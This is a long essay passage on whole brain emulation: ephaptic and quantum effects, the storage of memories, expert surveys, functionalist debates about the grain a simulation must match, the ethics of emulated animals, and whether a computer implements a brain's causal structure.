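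Neurons can also affect one another through electric fields, without a synapse. When a fibre fires, current flows back through the surrounding fluid. If there is little fluid, some of the current passes through neighbouring fibres and makes them more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic transmission. Most of the brain has enough fluid or insulating myelin to keep the effect small, but Sandberg and Bostrom mention possible exceptions in the smell system and in tightly packed nerves that have lost their myelin. They also note that everyday external electric fields have relatively little effect on the nervous system, although this doesn't rule out stronger effects between fibres that almost touch.

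To include these fields everywhere, a model could divide the human brain into about 1.4 trillion cubes, each 10 micrometres wide. Storing twelve one-byte numbers per cube would take a modest 17 terabytes or so. The computation would be much more demanding, since Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to match that of a detailed compartment model of every neuron and glial cell. Adding a direct electrical link between neighbouring fibres, in the few places where experiments show that the fields matter, would take less computation.

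### Quantum proposals

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. Penrose and Hameroff think superpositions in the microtubules do something that ordinary signalling between neurons can't.

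The main objection is that superpositions don't last long in warm, wet tissue. Contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that this takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, which is ten billion times longer than even the longest of these times. Hameroff and others reply that cells may have ways of protecting superpositions for longer. They may be right, but they would also need to show that neurons use the protected states for something. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary quantum chemistry.

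Ordinary quantum chemistry is no problem for emulation. Quantum physics determines the shape of an ion channel and how easily sodium passes through it, but a modeller can measure the resulting current and use that number in the equations. Penrose and Hameroff's proposal would be a problem if it were correct, because the quantum states themselves would carry information.

Sandberg and Bostrom work out what this would cost. They estimate that the brain has about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored a single quantum bit, and all of them formed one quantum system, an ordinary computer would have to keep track of

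2^(10¹⁶)

numbers, which is impossible. (Written out, this figure has about three thousand trillion digits.) If only the microtubules within a cell worked together, the brain would be more like 10¹¹ linked quantum computers with 130,000 quantum bits each. If the microtubules computed in an ordinary, non-quantum way, one estimate is 10¹⁹ bytes and 10²⁸ FLOPS, which is comparable to levels 7 to 9 in the table of levels. Sandberg and Bostrom find these capacities suspiciously large. If single cells could compute so much, it would be hard to explain why animals evolved big brains, which use a lot of energy.

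Their remark that simulating every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough also covers theories of mind that use standard quantum physics, provided the simulation is fully quantum. A quantum computer could in principle run such a simulation. The remark doesn't obviously cover Penrose's theory. He argues that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can calculate and comes from physics no program can reproduce. If he were right, adding detail to a simulation would never be enough. But he would need evidence both that people have such an ability and that undiscovered physics explains it, and few neuroscientists accept either claim.

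### Where the brain keeps a memory

An emulation with slightly wrong dopamine levels might be moody or slow to learn, but one without the original person's memories might not be that person. Modellers therefore have to consider memory separately and know where the brain stores it before deciding what to scan.

Long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that her brain's electrical activity stops, and she still has her memories afterwards. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) also point out in *What are memories made of?* that blocking protein production during or soon after training disrupts a new memory, but blocking it six or more days later doesn't affect recall. A scan of a dead brain would lose whatever exists only as ongoing activity, such as a phone number the person was repeating to herself. Sandberg and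 Bostrom expect the emulated person to forget the time just before the scan but not who she is.

The most widely held view is that the lasting record of a memory consists of which neurons connect and how strongly. In one of the best tests of this view, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues gave mice an engineered protein that collects in recently strengthened dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit. They then trained the mice to stay on a rotating rod. When light hits the protein, the spines shrink. The review *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* reports that shrinking them erased the new skill but left a different, previously learned one intact.

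This is strong evidence that particular synapses matter to a particular memory, but it covers only a short period. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* notes that the light worked immediately or one day after training, but not after two days. The researchers attribute this to the protein marking, by the second day, spines that had grown for reasons unrelated to the task.

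Another experiment reversed the loss. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, researchers taught mice to fear a tone. A day later, they used light to weaken synapses they had primed beforehand in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The mice froze much less at the tone for up to 14 days, but they still feared the place where they had received a shock. Strengthening the same synapses brought the fear of the tone back. The brain must have kept some record of the memory while the synapses were weak, since the light pulses contained no information about the tone.

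A study by Tomás Ryan and colleagues also suggests that synaptic strength isn't the whole record of a memory. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes the experiment. Just after fear training, the team gave mice a drug that prevented the usual strengthening of synapses. The mice behaved as if they had forgotten, but they froze when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during training. Hoshiba and colleagues conclude that strengthened synapses are important for forming a memory and recalling it naturally, even if artificial recall can work without them. The researchers also supplied some of the missing information themselves, by labelling the cells that belonged to the memory and activating them with light.

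The rival view is that molecules inside the cell hold at least part of the record. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment for this view. The researchers gave sea slugs repeated electric shocks to the tail over two days. Afterwards, a light touch made the trained slugs withdraw their siphon, a breathing tube, for an average of 56 seconds, compared with about one second for untrained slugs. The researchers then took RNA, which cells copy from their genes, from the nervous systems of both groups and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked.

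A day later, slugs given RNA from trained animals withdrew their siphons for an average of 38.0 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for slugs given RNA from untrained animals (seven slugs per group). A drug that blocks DNA methylation, a chemical change that can switch genes on or off, prevented the effect. In cells in a dish, RNA from trained slugs made sensory neurons fire about 57% more spikes in response to a current, but had no such effect on motor neurons.

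Sensitization is a general increase in a reflex, so RNA could produce it by making sensory neurons more excitable, without recording anything specific about the shocks. The result therefore doesn't show that RNA can store a memory such as the route through a maze. It still matters for emulation, because a wiring map would miss the change in excitability. The review *Neural ensembles* also treats both the excitability of cells and the strength of synapses as things that change with learning.

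*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) concludes that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive proof is still lacking. Glanzman also worked on the sea slug experiment, so he is unlikely to be biased toward the synaptic view.

Later work makes the two views harder to separate. Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, trained mice to expect a shock in a certain box. In hippocampal cells that had been active during training, they changed the chemical marks around a single gene, *Arc*, without changing its DNA sequence. The mice froze less in the box when the marks made the gene less active, and more when the marks made it more active. This worked even when the editing began four days after training, and the researchers could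 undo the increase in the same animal. But *Arc* helps regulate changes in synapses, so the marks may control how strongly synapses express a memory rather than store what the memory is about.

Even if molecules inside the cell store part of a memory, a running emulation has to include only their effect and may not have to simulate the molecules themselves. If learning changes how excitable each neuron is, for example, a scan would have to reveal this, perhaps by measuring certain molecules, but the model could represent it with one extra number per neuron. At eight bytes, that number would add 0.01% to the 80 kilobytes that a level 4 neuron needs. To form new memories, the model would also need a rule for how the number changes with experience. The scan can therefore require much finer detail than the simulation.

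### What neuroscientists and brain preservers expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 were specialists in memory traces and 279 had work in the programme of a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12% and 7% respectively, and 230 respondents finished the survey.

Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". A majority also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would, in at least some cases, require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has. Respondents did not agree on exactly which features matter,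 but most thought that atomic-level details could be ignored. Only 5.2% thought that reading a memory would require information about quantum properties.

The survey respondents then estimated the probability that an animal's brain, after ideal chemical preservation, could in theory be used to build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% with recordings from other members of the species, and 62% with earlier recordings from the same animal. That fits Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's results with simulated networks.

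Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. Their median probability that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories was 41%, but their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. They gave about the same probability for emulating the whole brain, which is odd because decoding a few memories should be much easier. Many people were probably giving rough guesses. The memory specialists were less optimistic about decoding than the conference group, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

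Practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope that future technology can revive them, have much the same disagreement. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) put the same statement about memory to them, and 17 of the 21 who chose a standard answer (81%) agreed. The sample was tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimistic, partly because some have a financial interest. Two of the neuroscientist survey's three authors, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie, also worked on this one.

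The practitioners agreed about synapses but not about scanning. They were asked which measurements would make them more than 95% confident that a preserved brain still contained what matters for identity and most long-term memories. Of those asked, 81% said traceable wiring would be enough, 43% said maps of biomolecules would, and 19% said no indirect measurement would. Robert Freitas has proposed repairing preserved brains after scanning them at a resolution of about 100 nanometres, which would work only if no smaller detail that matters to identity has to be seen directly. Kenneth Hayworth has proposed slicing a brain and imaging it with electron microscopes, which would show much finer structure, but critics object that this would miss the molecules.

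McKenzie and colleagues don't think anyone can settle this yet, and report that most people in the field want to preserve as much molecular structure as possible. That is sensible whichever view of memory is right, because a modeller can later discard unnecessary measurements but can't recover molecular details that preservation destroyed.

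## Whether a functional match at some level is sufficient for a mind

Suppose researchers scanned a well-preserved brain, measured everything they needed, and ran a model that responded to the world much as the brain would have done. The usual argument that this model would have a mind has three premises:

1. Mental states depend only on functional organisation at some grain.
2. An emulation can reproduce a brain's organisation at that grain.
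3. The computer running the emulation then has that organisation.

If all three are true, the computer has the brain's mental states.

Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects that connects a system's inputs, inner states and outputs. The grain is how finely we specify that pattern. A coarse description of somebody's pain mentions an injury, a wish for relief and a cry. A finer one mentions every spike along the way, and a still finer one the opening of every ion channel. (Some critics accept premises 1 and 2 but think that a computer only represents the organisation it calculates, which is a dispute about premise 3.)

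A finer grain makes premise 1 easier to accept and premise 2 harder. Two systems that match in every spike also match in whatever the spikes determine, so if a coarse match is enough for a mind, a fine match must be enough too. A cautious functionalist could demand a match down to single molecules, but then no feasible emulation would qualify. The argument works only if some grain is both fine enough for a mind and coarse enough to emulate.

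On premise 2, Linssen and Koene see no fundamental reason why a simulation couldn't include enough biophysical detail to behave indistinguishably from a particular person's brain. The physicist Adrian Kent is less sure. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), he points out that emulation relies on a finite set of features being enough to describe all human behaviour, and that nobody knows whether neurons and synapses are enough. He adds that even if such a set exists, it doesn't follow that an emulation is conscious, unless one already holds a functionalist view of consciousness. Building emulations successfully would therefore support premise 2 but not premise 1.

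### Too coarse and too fine

In his 1978 paper *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block described the problem of choosing how finely to specify the brain's organisation. He imagined giving a billion people in China radios and simple instructions, so that together they would control an artificial body as a brain does. If we specify the organisation coarsely enough, this crowd has it, and functionalists have to say that the crowd as a whole can be in pain, which Block found very hard to believe. But if we specify it finely enough to exclude the crowd, for instance by mentioning the chemistry of human neurons, we may also exclude octopuses, which do seem to feel pain.

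Block later gave a more vivid example of the coarse end. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar presents it as an enormous Excel workbook that replaces a person's brain. At each moment the computer looks up the body's sensory state in the first column, sends the muscles the command in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Somebody has filled in the sheets so that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain. Most functionalists deny that the workbook has a mind. Pelczar disagrees because he thinks only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters.

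No such workbook could exist. If a body could receive only 100 different inputs and got one each second, there would be

100¹⁰ = 10²⁰

possible sequences after ten seconds, and the right response could depend on which of them had occurred. The philosopher Rosa Cao uses the impossibility of such systems to defend functionalism. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that it's a mistake to describe them as having the right organisation, because the laws of nature would prevent them from having it. This is a good reason not to give the example much weight as a prediction about real machines. It doesn't tell us which organisation a mind needs, though.

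Our sense that the crowd in China has no mind is also weak evidence. A hundred billion cells exchanging chemicals don't seem likely to have a mind either, and we believe they can have one mainly because each of us is an example.

The other half of Block's dilemma is a weaker objection to the argument for emulation than to functionalism as a general theory. If pain *is* a certain fine-grained role, then an octopus that lacks the role cannot feel pain. But premise 1 requires only that a match be sufficient, so we can demand that an emulation of a human brain match it very finely and still allow that octopuses feel pain for some other reason. Too fine a grain wastes effort and may make emulation impractical, but the result of choosing one too coarse could be a system with no mind.

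### Comparing brains and minds at the same grain

Hilary Putnam's evidence for multiple realizability was that animals with very different brains all seem to feel pain. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that this compares brains in more detail than minds. As Cao summarises their point, if we compared the brains of a person and an octopus as loosely as we use the word "pain", the brains would have as much in common as the pains. A closer comparison would show differences in the causes and effects of the pain as well as in the brains.

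An experiment on ferrets shows why it matters how finely we compare brains. Surgeons redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see, which looks like sight in a different kind of tissue. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics reply that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So their sight was not quite the same as normal sight, and the tissue supporting it was more like visual cortex than it first seemed.

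There are better examples of one function in different materials. Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, discusses lateral inhibition, in which active cells in the eye dampen their neighbours. Suppose each cell's response is its own input minus a fifth of the input to each neighbour, and six cells in the middle of a row receive

10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20

Their responses are then

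6, 6, 4, 14, 12, 12

Away from the edge, bright and dark cells now differ by only 6, but the two cells at the edge still differ by 10. The last dark cell responds less than the other dark cells and the first bright cell more than the other bright ones, so the edge stands out. Horseshoe crabs sharpen edges this way with tangled fibres that release histamine, and mammals do it with orderly layers of cells that use a different transmitter. Engineers have built silicon retinas that do it without transmitters. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, adds that neuroscientists have their own concept of multiple realization, called degeneracy, which the lobster circuits illustrated.

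These cases show that some brain functions can occur in different materials, but lateral inhibition is a simple operation, and nobody claims that a silicon retina sees anything. Bechtel and Mundale's objection implies that a coarse match between an emulation and a brain would support at most a coarse conclusion. If a model shares only the broad role of pain with a woman's brain, we might infer that it has some kind of pain, but not that its pain feels like hers, as success at level 6b requires.

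### Four proposed grains

The coarsest serious proposal is that only psychological roles matter, such as those of beliefs, desires and perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. An American sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. We can predict that he will dial another 1 because we know what he saw, what he knows and what he intends. A description of his neurons and muscles would miss this pattern, because many different physical events could fit it.

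Two leading theories of consciousness also explain it in terms of functional roles, and *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum 2022) describes both as favorable to emulation. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious if it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. On the higher-order thought theory, a state is conscious if the system has a suitable thought about it. Neither theory mentions neurons. But the best level for predicting what someone will do isn't necessarily the level that determines what they feel.

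David Chalmers proposed a different standard in 1995, that the grain must be fine enough to determine a system's behavioural capacities. He had good reason to, because people's statements about their own experience are behaviour, and at any coarser grain two systems could share an organisation yet describe their experiences differently. If neuropeptides affect what an animal can do, the organisation must include their effects, though perhaps not the peptides themselves, since the standard doesn't require any particular kind of part.

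Many functionalists instead require a match in the processing of individual neurons throughout the brain, which Pelczar calls the dominant view. This excludes the workbook because its inner workings are nothing like a brain's. It is less clear why we should stop at neurons. Cao quotes William Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain". A neuron also has parts that perform functions, and different parts might perform the same functions.

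The most fine-grained proposals for what a simulation must match include the roles of biological processes within or outside individual neurons, such as chemical signals, glial activity and electrical rhythms. Their defenders argue that these processes help determine what a brain does, and that philosophers left them out mainly because early computer models did.

### What a replacement neuron would have to match

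In 1980 Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing the cells in your brain, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. He thought you would probably go on speaking just as you do now. Chalmers developed the story into an argument that your experience wouldn't change either. Block objects that this assumes the point in dispute, because unchanged behaviour doesn't prove unchanged experience. The story is still useful because anyone who describes the chip has to specify what it must match.

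Matching a cell's spikes is not enough. Cao argues that a cell's "output" should include changes to its own state, because these alter how it responds later. She also notes that a branch of a neuron can produce local spikes and release transmitter without much effect on the cell body, so a chip that copied only the main output would miss these signals. Block mentions gap junctions, through which many kinds of molecule pass directly between cells.

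The chip must also match the original cell's timing. If each chip passes on its signal half a millisecond late, a signal that crosses ten chips arrives five milliseconds late, while one that crosses ten original cells arrives on time. If the next cell fires only when both signals arrive within three milliseconds of each other, it stops firing. Slowing every cell equally would avoid this problem inside the brain, but the person would then react too slowly to the world.

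Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, concludes that no functional duplicate in different hardware is perfect. Small differences in timing and chemistry always remain, so functional similarity comes in degrees. As chips replace more cells, these differences accumulate, and experience could change too.

Chalmers has replied, much as Sandberg and Bostrom did about emulations, that each chip only needs to be accurate to within the brain's own noise, so "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through their normal activity and never respond twice in exactly the same way, so comparing single responses misses effects that build up over time. He is right that the comparison must include the rules by which cells change, but those rules are part of the organisation, and an emulation can include them.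 If its errors stay within the brain's own variation over months as well as milliseconds, the remaining differences are no larger than those between two possible histories of the same person. It would be odd if those differences alone removed her mind.

### One molecule with several jobs

Cao doubts that many materials could meet these requirements. She argues that Putnam's bet on multiple realizability looks much worse now that neuroscientists know how much brains do besides sending spikes. Evolution has mixed the brain's energy supply with its signalling, so one molecule often has several jobs. ATP, for instance, supplies cells with energy and acts as a signal between them. A substitute would have to do both, and its by-products would have to fit the jobs of other molecules too.

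She uses the brain's colour to explain how a property can matter without having a function. The brain's greyish-pink colour plays no role in thought. Yet probably no set of green materials could do everything the brain does, so a green functional duplicate may be impossible.

Cao remains a functionalist. She accepts for the sake of argument that anything with the same organisation would have the same mental states, but she challenges premise 2 by questioning whether anything very unlike a brain could have that organisation. Block's view is more radical, because he thinks biology may contribute something to consciousness that isn't functional, which would make premise 1 false.

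A functionalist can reply that a substitute needs to do only the jobs that matter to the mind. If ATP's role as fuel only keeps the cell alive, a chip with a battery doesn't need to reproduce it. Software has a further advantage over a physical substitute because it can represent a molecule's two jobs with two separate numbers, without needing one material that does both.

Cao's argument is still serious, because nobody has a list of the functions that matter to the mind. She also points out that simulating a single interaction between proteins for less than a millisecond takes a lot of computation. If the organisation that matters to the mind included a great many such interactions, a computer might be unable to reproduce it in the time and space available. But she limits her doubts to the whole collection of states that make up ordinary mental life, and is agnostic or even optimistic about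 copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions.

### Brain rhythms and metabolism

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), Godfrey-Smith proposes that simplified models miss the electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. These are slower than the signals that pass from cell to cell. The two affect each other, but he thinks they are partly distinct. The rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, in people and in much simpler animals.

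Some of his best evidence comes from flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. The flicker left a trace in the fly's brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object had its attention. Flies usually prefer the larger one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the flies attended to it more, and the brain's own rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second became locked to that object's flicker.

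This is an association, and Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that the rhythm could still be a by-product. He finds it more persuasive that people did better at memory tasks when electrical stimulation through the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised. Block has reasonably asked him why flickering electric lights don't affect experience more obviously if rhythms matter so much to it.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks brain rhythms have the right structure to explain experience. Mood, tiredness, sounds and bodily feelings all affect how a single moment feels, much as many influences can modify one large pattern of brain activity. But the surface of a pond also responds to many influences at once, so the resemblance alone is a weak argument.

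If the rhythms matter because they help distant cells fire together, a functionalist can include them in the functional organisation, and someone building an emulation can add them to the model. Godfrey-Smith replies that calculating a rhythm isn't the same as having one, and that a conscious machine would need hardware in which something like the rhythm physically occurs. His reply concerns premise 3 more than the level of detail.

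In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith makes a broader case from living activity. He tries to explain experience in stages, from physical processes to life, then to simple forms of cognition, and then from cognition in a metabolising creature to experience. Functionalists can accept this as an account of how minds evolved without accepting that every mind must metabolise. If low energy makes a person tired and slow to think, a model can include that effect without metabolising anything. Godfrey-Smith also allows that a suitable artificial system might not have to be alive.

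### Below the level of the neuron

Mandelbaum is sceptical of emulation for a different reason. He thinks its appeal is that engineers could copy a brain's wiring without understanding how the brain works, and he argues that wiring is not enough. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing their brain's wiring. Hormones affect aggression. In the roundworm, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. He concludes that either consciousness depends on biology itself, or the functional roles that matter are played by things smaller than neurons, a position he calls subneural functionalism. If those things were single molecules, emulation would be out of reach for a very long time.

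The evidence from worms and flies supports him about wiring. But the proposal always included more than a connectome, since the levels that the Oxford workshop favoured include some of what happens inside cells. Simulating a subneural role might need only a few extra variables per cell, far less than a copy of every molecule. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book on a society of emulations, judged two of the paper's three key claims true but long known, and the third false.

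Mandelbaum also reports an argument of Block's for the biological view. In a classic experiment, people briefly saw three rows of four letters. Asked for all the letters, they could report only three or four. But if they were cued to one row after the letters vanished, they could report three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Block infers that they experienced all twelve letters although only a few became available for report, so being conscious can't be the same as being available.

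Even if Block is right about the letters, the experiment counts only against theories that identify consciousness with a coarse psychological role. Some activity in the visual system must have briefly held information about all twelve letters, or the cue would not have worked. A neuron-level emulation would reproduce that activity, so the experiment gives no reason to favor a biological theory over one based on a finer functional role.

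Finally, Mandelbaum worries that emulations without feelings would have no desires, and so would do nothing and perhaps believe nothing. This is a fair worry about a connectome alone, but it can't apply to an emulation that satisfies premise 2. If a model of an energetic woman sat idle, it would have failed to reproduce how her brain works. If the model gets up and makes breakfast, something in it is playing the role of desire, whether or not it feels anything. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological view is a live possibility, which is reasonable.

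### The fly model at each grain

The simplified-neuron model that steers Eon's fly can trigger feeding and grooming. The table compares what each proposal requires with what the model has.

| Proposed grain | What the model would have to match | How far it does |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | How all the fly's motor signals depend on its senses | In a few routes, such as sugar to the proboscis |
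| Psychological roles | States that work like hunger, attention and learning | Hardly at all |
| Behavioural capacities | Everything the fly can do | Poorly, since other software supplies the walking |
| Neuron-level roles | How each neuron responds and changes | Partly, in a few circuits |
| Finer biological roles | Peptides, glial cells and rhythms | Almost not at all |

None of these proposals implies that the present model has a fly's mind. It qualifies for even one mental state only if we describe the state's role very loosely, for instance by defining tasting sugar as whatever state is caused by sugar and causes eating. The model has such a state, but so would a toy with a sugar sensor and a motorised mouth. This is the side of Block's dilemma on which a coarse functional description attributes mental states to too many systems.

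The proposals would disagree about a better model. Suppose researchers added a nerve cord, background activity, hunger and learning, but still left out the neurons' branches and ion channels, until the simulated fly could do everything a real one does. Its states would then play the psychological roles, so it would meet Chalmers's standard. Whether it met the neuron-level standard would depend on how closely its simplified neurons matched real ones. Godfrey-Smith would still look for physical rhythms, which he finds in the brains of living flies.

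Building that model might still require some biology. Cao cites experiments in which astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly controlled how fruit flies follow chemicals and respond when startled. To reproduce the fly's behaviour, a model would have to include what those cells do, even if it represented each of them with a single number.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the grain

Experiments can show that a simulation is too coarse to reproduce behaviour. If a simulated fly without peptides stops eating when a real fly would continue, the simulation has left out something that affects how flies behave. But once a simulation is detailed enough to reproduce behaviour, behavioural experiments can't show whether the mind depends on finer details.

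Two philosophers might disagree about whether a successful neuron-level emulation of a woman has experiences. One thinks that reproducing the functional roles of her neurons is sufficient, and the other thinks that experience also requires the right chemistry. Both expect the emulation to laugh at her favourite jokes and pull its hand away from a flame. Because their views make this behaviour equally likely (a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule), observing it should not change either philosopher's mind.

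Asking the emulation doesn't settle whether it has a mind. If it says "I can taste the coffee", it says so because it reproduces the processes that would have made the woman say it. The philosopher who thinks a mind requires chemistry would also expect it to say this, and to insist with apparent sincerity that he was wrong. Carboncopies writes that assumptions about the philosophy of mind deeply influence the criteria by which we would judge an emulation.

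Dung, in *Consciousness without biology*, recommends treating consciousness as a natural kind, whose nature we discover by finding what best explains the observed patterns among features that seem related to it. He argues that we can already foresee findings that would give us reason to attribute consciousness to some non-biological systems. One obstacle is that the candidate features nearly always occur together in animals. An anaesthetic, for example, changes a brain's spikes, its rhythms and some of its chemistry at once, so it is hard to tell which change removes the experience.

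Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many views that closely link consciousness and biology leave open the possibility of conscious machines. For example, human pain might always involve certain cells even if pain in general does not require them.

### Acting while the grain is unknown

Researchers may have to decide how to treat emulated animals before anyone answers these questions. In the 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg proposed a "principle of assuming the most", under which researchers should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if it would be wrong to do something to a mouse, it would be wrong to do it to an emulated mouse. The reasoning is that mistakenly protecting a mindless program usually does less harm than mistakenly tormenting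 a creature that can suffer.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a related approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence can help people design precautions. He takes seriously the possibility that emulated animals could be sentience candidates, and thinks precautions should be proportionate to the risk. This leaves more room than Sandberg's principle does for treating an emulation differently from the animal.

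An obvious objection is that such rules protect too much. Shiu and colleagues ran a hundred versions of their fly model with shuffled connections. Nobody thinks they should have asked an ethics committee about each one, and a rule that covered every model with an animal's name on it would slow research for very little reason. It could even harm real animals. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a living fly suffers in some experiment, and a one in a thousand chance that a simulated fly does. Replacing one living fly with 20 simulated ones then reduces the expected number of suffering flies from 0.1 to 0.02. Someone who counted each simulation as a fly would think that the change made things 20 times worse. (The probabilities are invented, but Godfrey-Smith also thinks we owe more caution to distant animals than to present-day computers.)

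Sandberg's principle is easier to defend if it applies only to models that match the original at a level of detail there is good reason to think is sufficient. The present fly model would fail that test, while the improved one with hunger and learning would pass it under several of the proposals. Even then, it would be hard to say how much protection is due, because software is easy to copy. Kent asks whether running the same conscious life many times identically matters many times as much as running it once, or about the same, and argues that ethicists have neglected the question. A laboratory that repeats a painful simulation a thousand times from the same random seed would need to answer it.

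## Whether the computer running the model has the right causal structure

A computer that runs a perfect model of a brain still has parts that connect differently from a brain's. Premise 3 in the argument for emulation is that this computer has the brain's functional organisation, and doesn't merely calculate what something with that organisation would do. To assess this premise, we have to distinguish the level of the model from the level of the machine. The level of the model is how detailed it is, as in the earlier comparisons. The level of the machine is which physical parts of the computer, such as transistors and memory cells, affect which others.

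Suppose a single processor runs a model of a billion neurons and takes a nanosecond to update each one, so a full round of updates takes a second. If each round represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, the processor needs 10,000 rounds, or nearly three hours, to simulate one second. At any moment it is changing the numbers for one neuron, while those for all the others sit in memory. In a brain, all the neurons change at once and each acts on its neighbours through its own synapses, whereas in the computer every influence passes through the processor, which reads some numbers, does the arithmetic and writes the result. A supercomputer divides the neurons among many processors, but each processor still handles many neurons in turn.

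The model neurons influence one another in the program, but it is less clear that anything in the computer does. A finer model wouldn't help, because the processor would treat ion channels as more numbers to update. The essay *Is the mind a program?* distinguishes a practical claim, that a fairly coarse brain simulation on an ordinary computer would have the same experience as the brain, from a theoretical claim about simulations of unlimited detail. Both claims depend on premise 3.

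### When a machine implements a computation

David Chalmers gives the best-known defence of the premise in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993. He says that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. It must be possible to group the system's physical states so that each group corresponds to one state of the computation. Whenever the computation would go from state A to state B, being in the group for A must reliably cause the system to enter the group for B.

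The word "reliably" is meant to exclude objects such as rocks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, meaning every machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. One such automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so over seven minutes we can use "A" for whatever states it is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for the rest. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton would. If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, Putnam's argument implies that the rock has one.

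Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has only labelled the one sequence of states the rock went through, after the fact. A real implementation would go from A to B however it came to be in A, and would also make the right transitions from states it never entered. Nothing ensures that the rock would still have gone from A to B if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03.

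This reply doesn't exclude enough. Chalmers shows that any object with a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays wherever you set it) implements every automaton that takes no input. Automata with inputs are harder to implement by accident, but he finds a similar problem with them. For example, one automaton works out whether the number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A device that always outputs 0 counts as an implementation of this automaton if it also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

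To close the loophole, Chalmers requires that the states have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, and each value must correspond to a separate physical region of the system. The rules specify how each value depends on the others. With three parts that can each be 0 or 1, there are eight states, and each has to lead to the right one of eight successors. The chance that arbitrary transitions would all be right is

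1 / 8⁸ ≈ 1 in 17 million

For 1,000 parts with ten possible values each, the chance is too small to mean anything, so we can stop worrying about rocks.

A computer running a neuron-level emulation seems to pass this test. One region of its memory holds the voltage of neuron i and another holds that of neuron j. If the number for j had been high enough to cause a spike, the processor would have written a different number for i. The definition requires the state of j to help cause the next state of i, but it allows that influence to pass through a processor that all the simulated neurons share.

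Chalmers thinks that any system with the right pattern of causes and effects has a mind. Critics often object that simulated water makes nothing wet and a simulated stomach digests nothing. Chalmers agrees that digestion, like every physical process, implements some computation, and that a desktop computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything. But he thinks that the right causal pattern is enough for a mind, though it isn't enough for digestion. The comparison with stomachs assumes that minds are like digestion in this respect, so it can't show that he is wrong.

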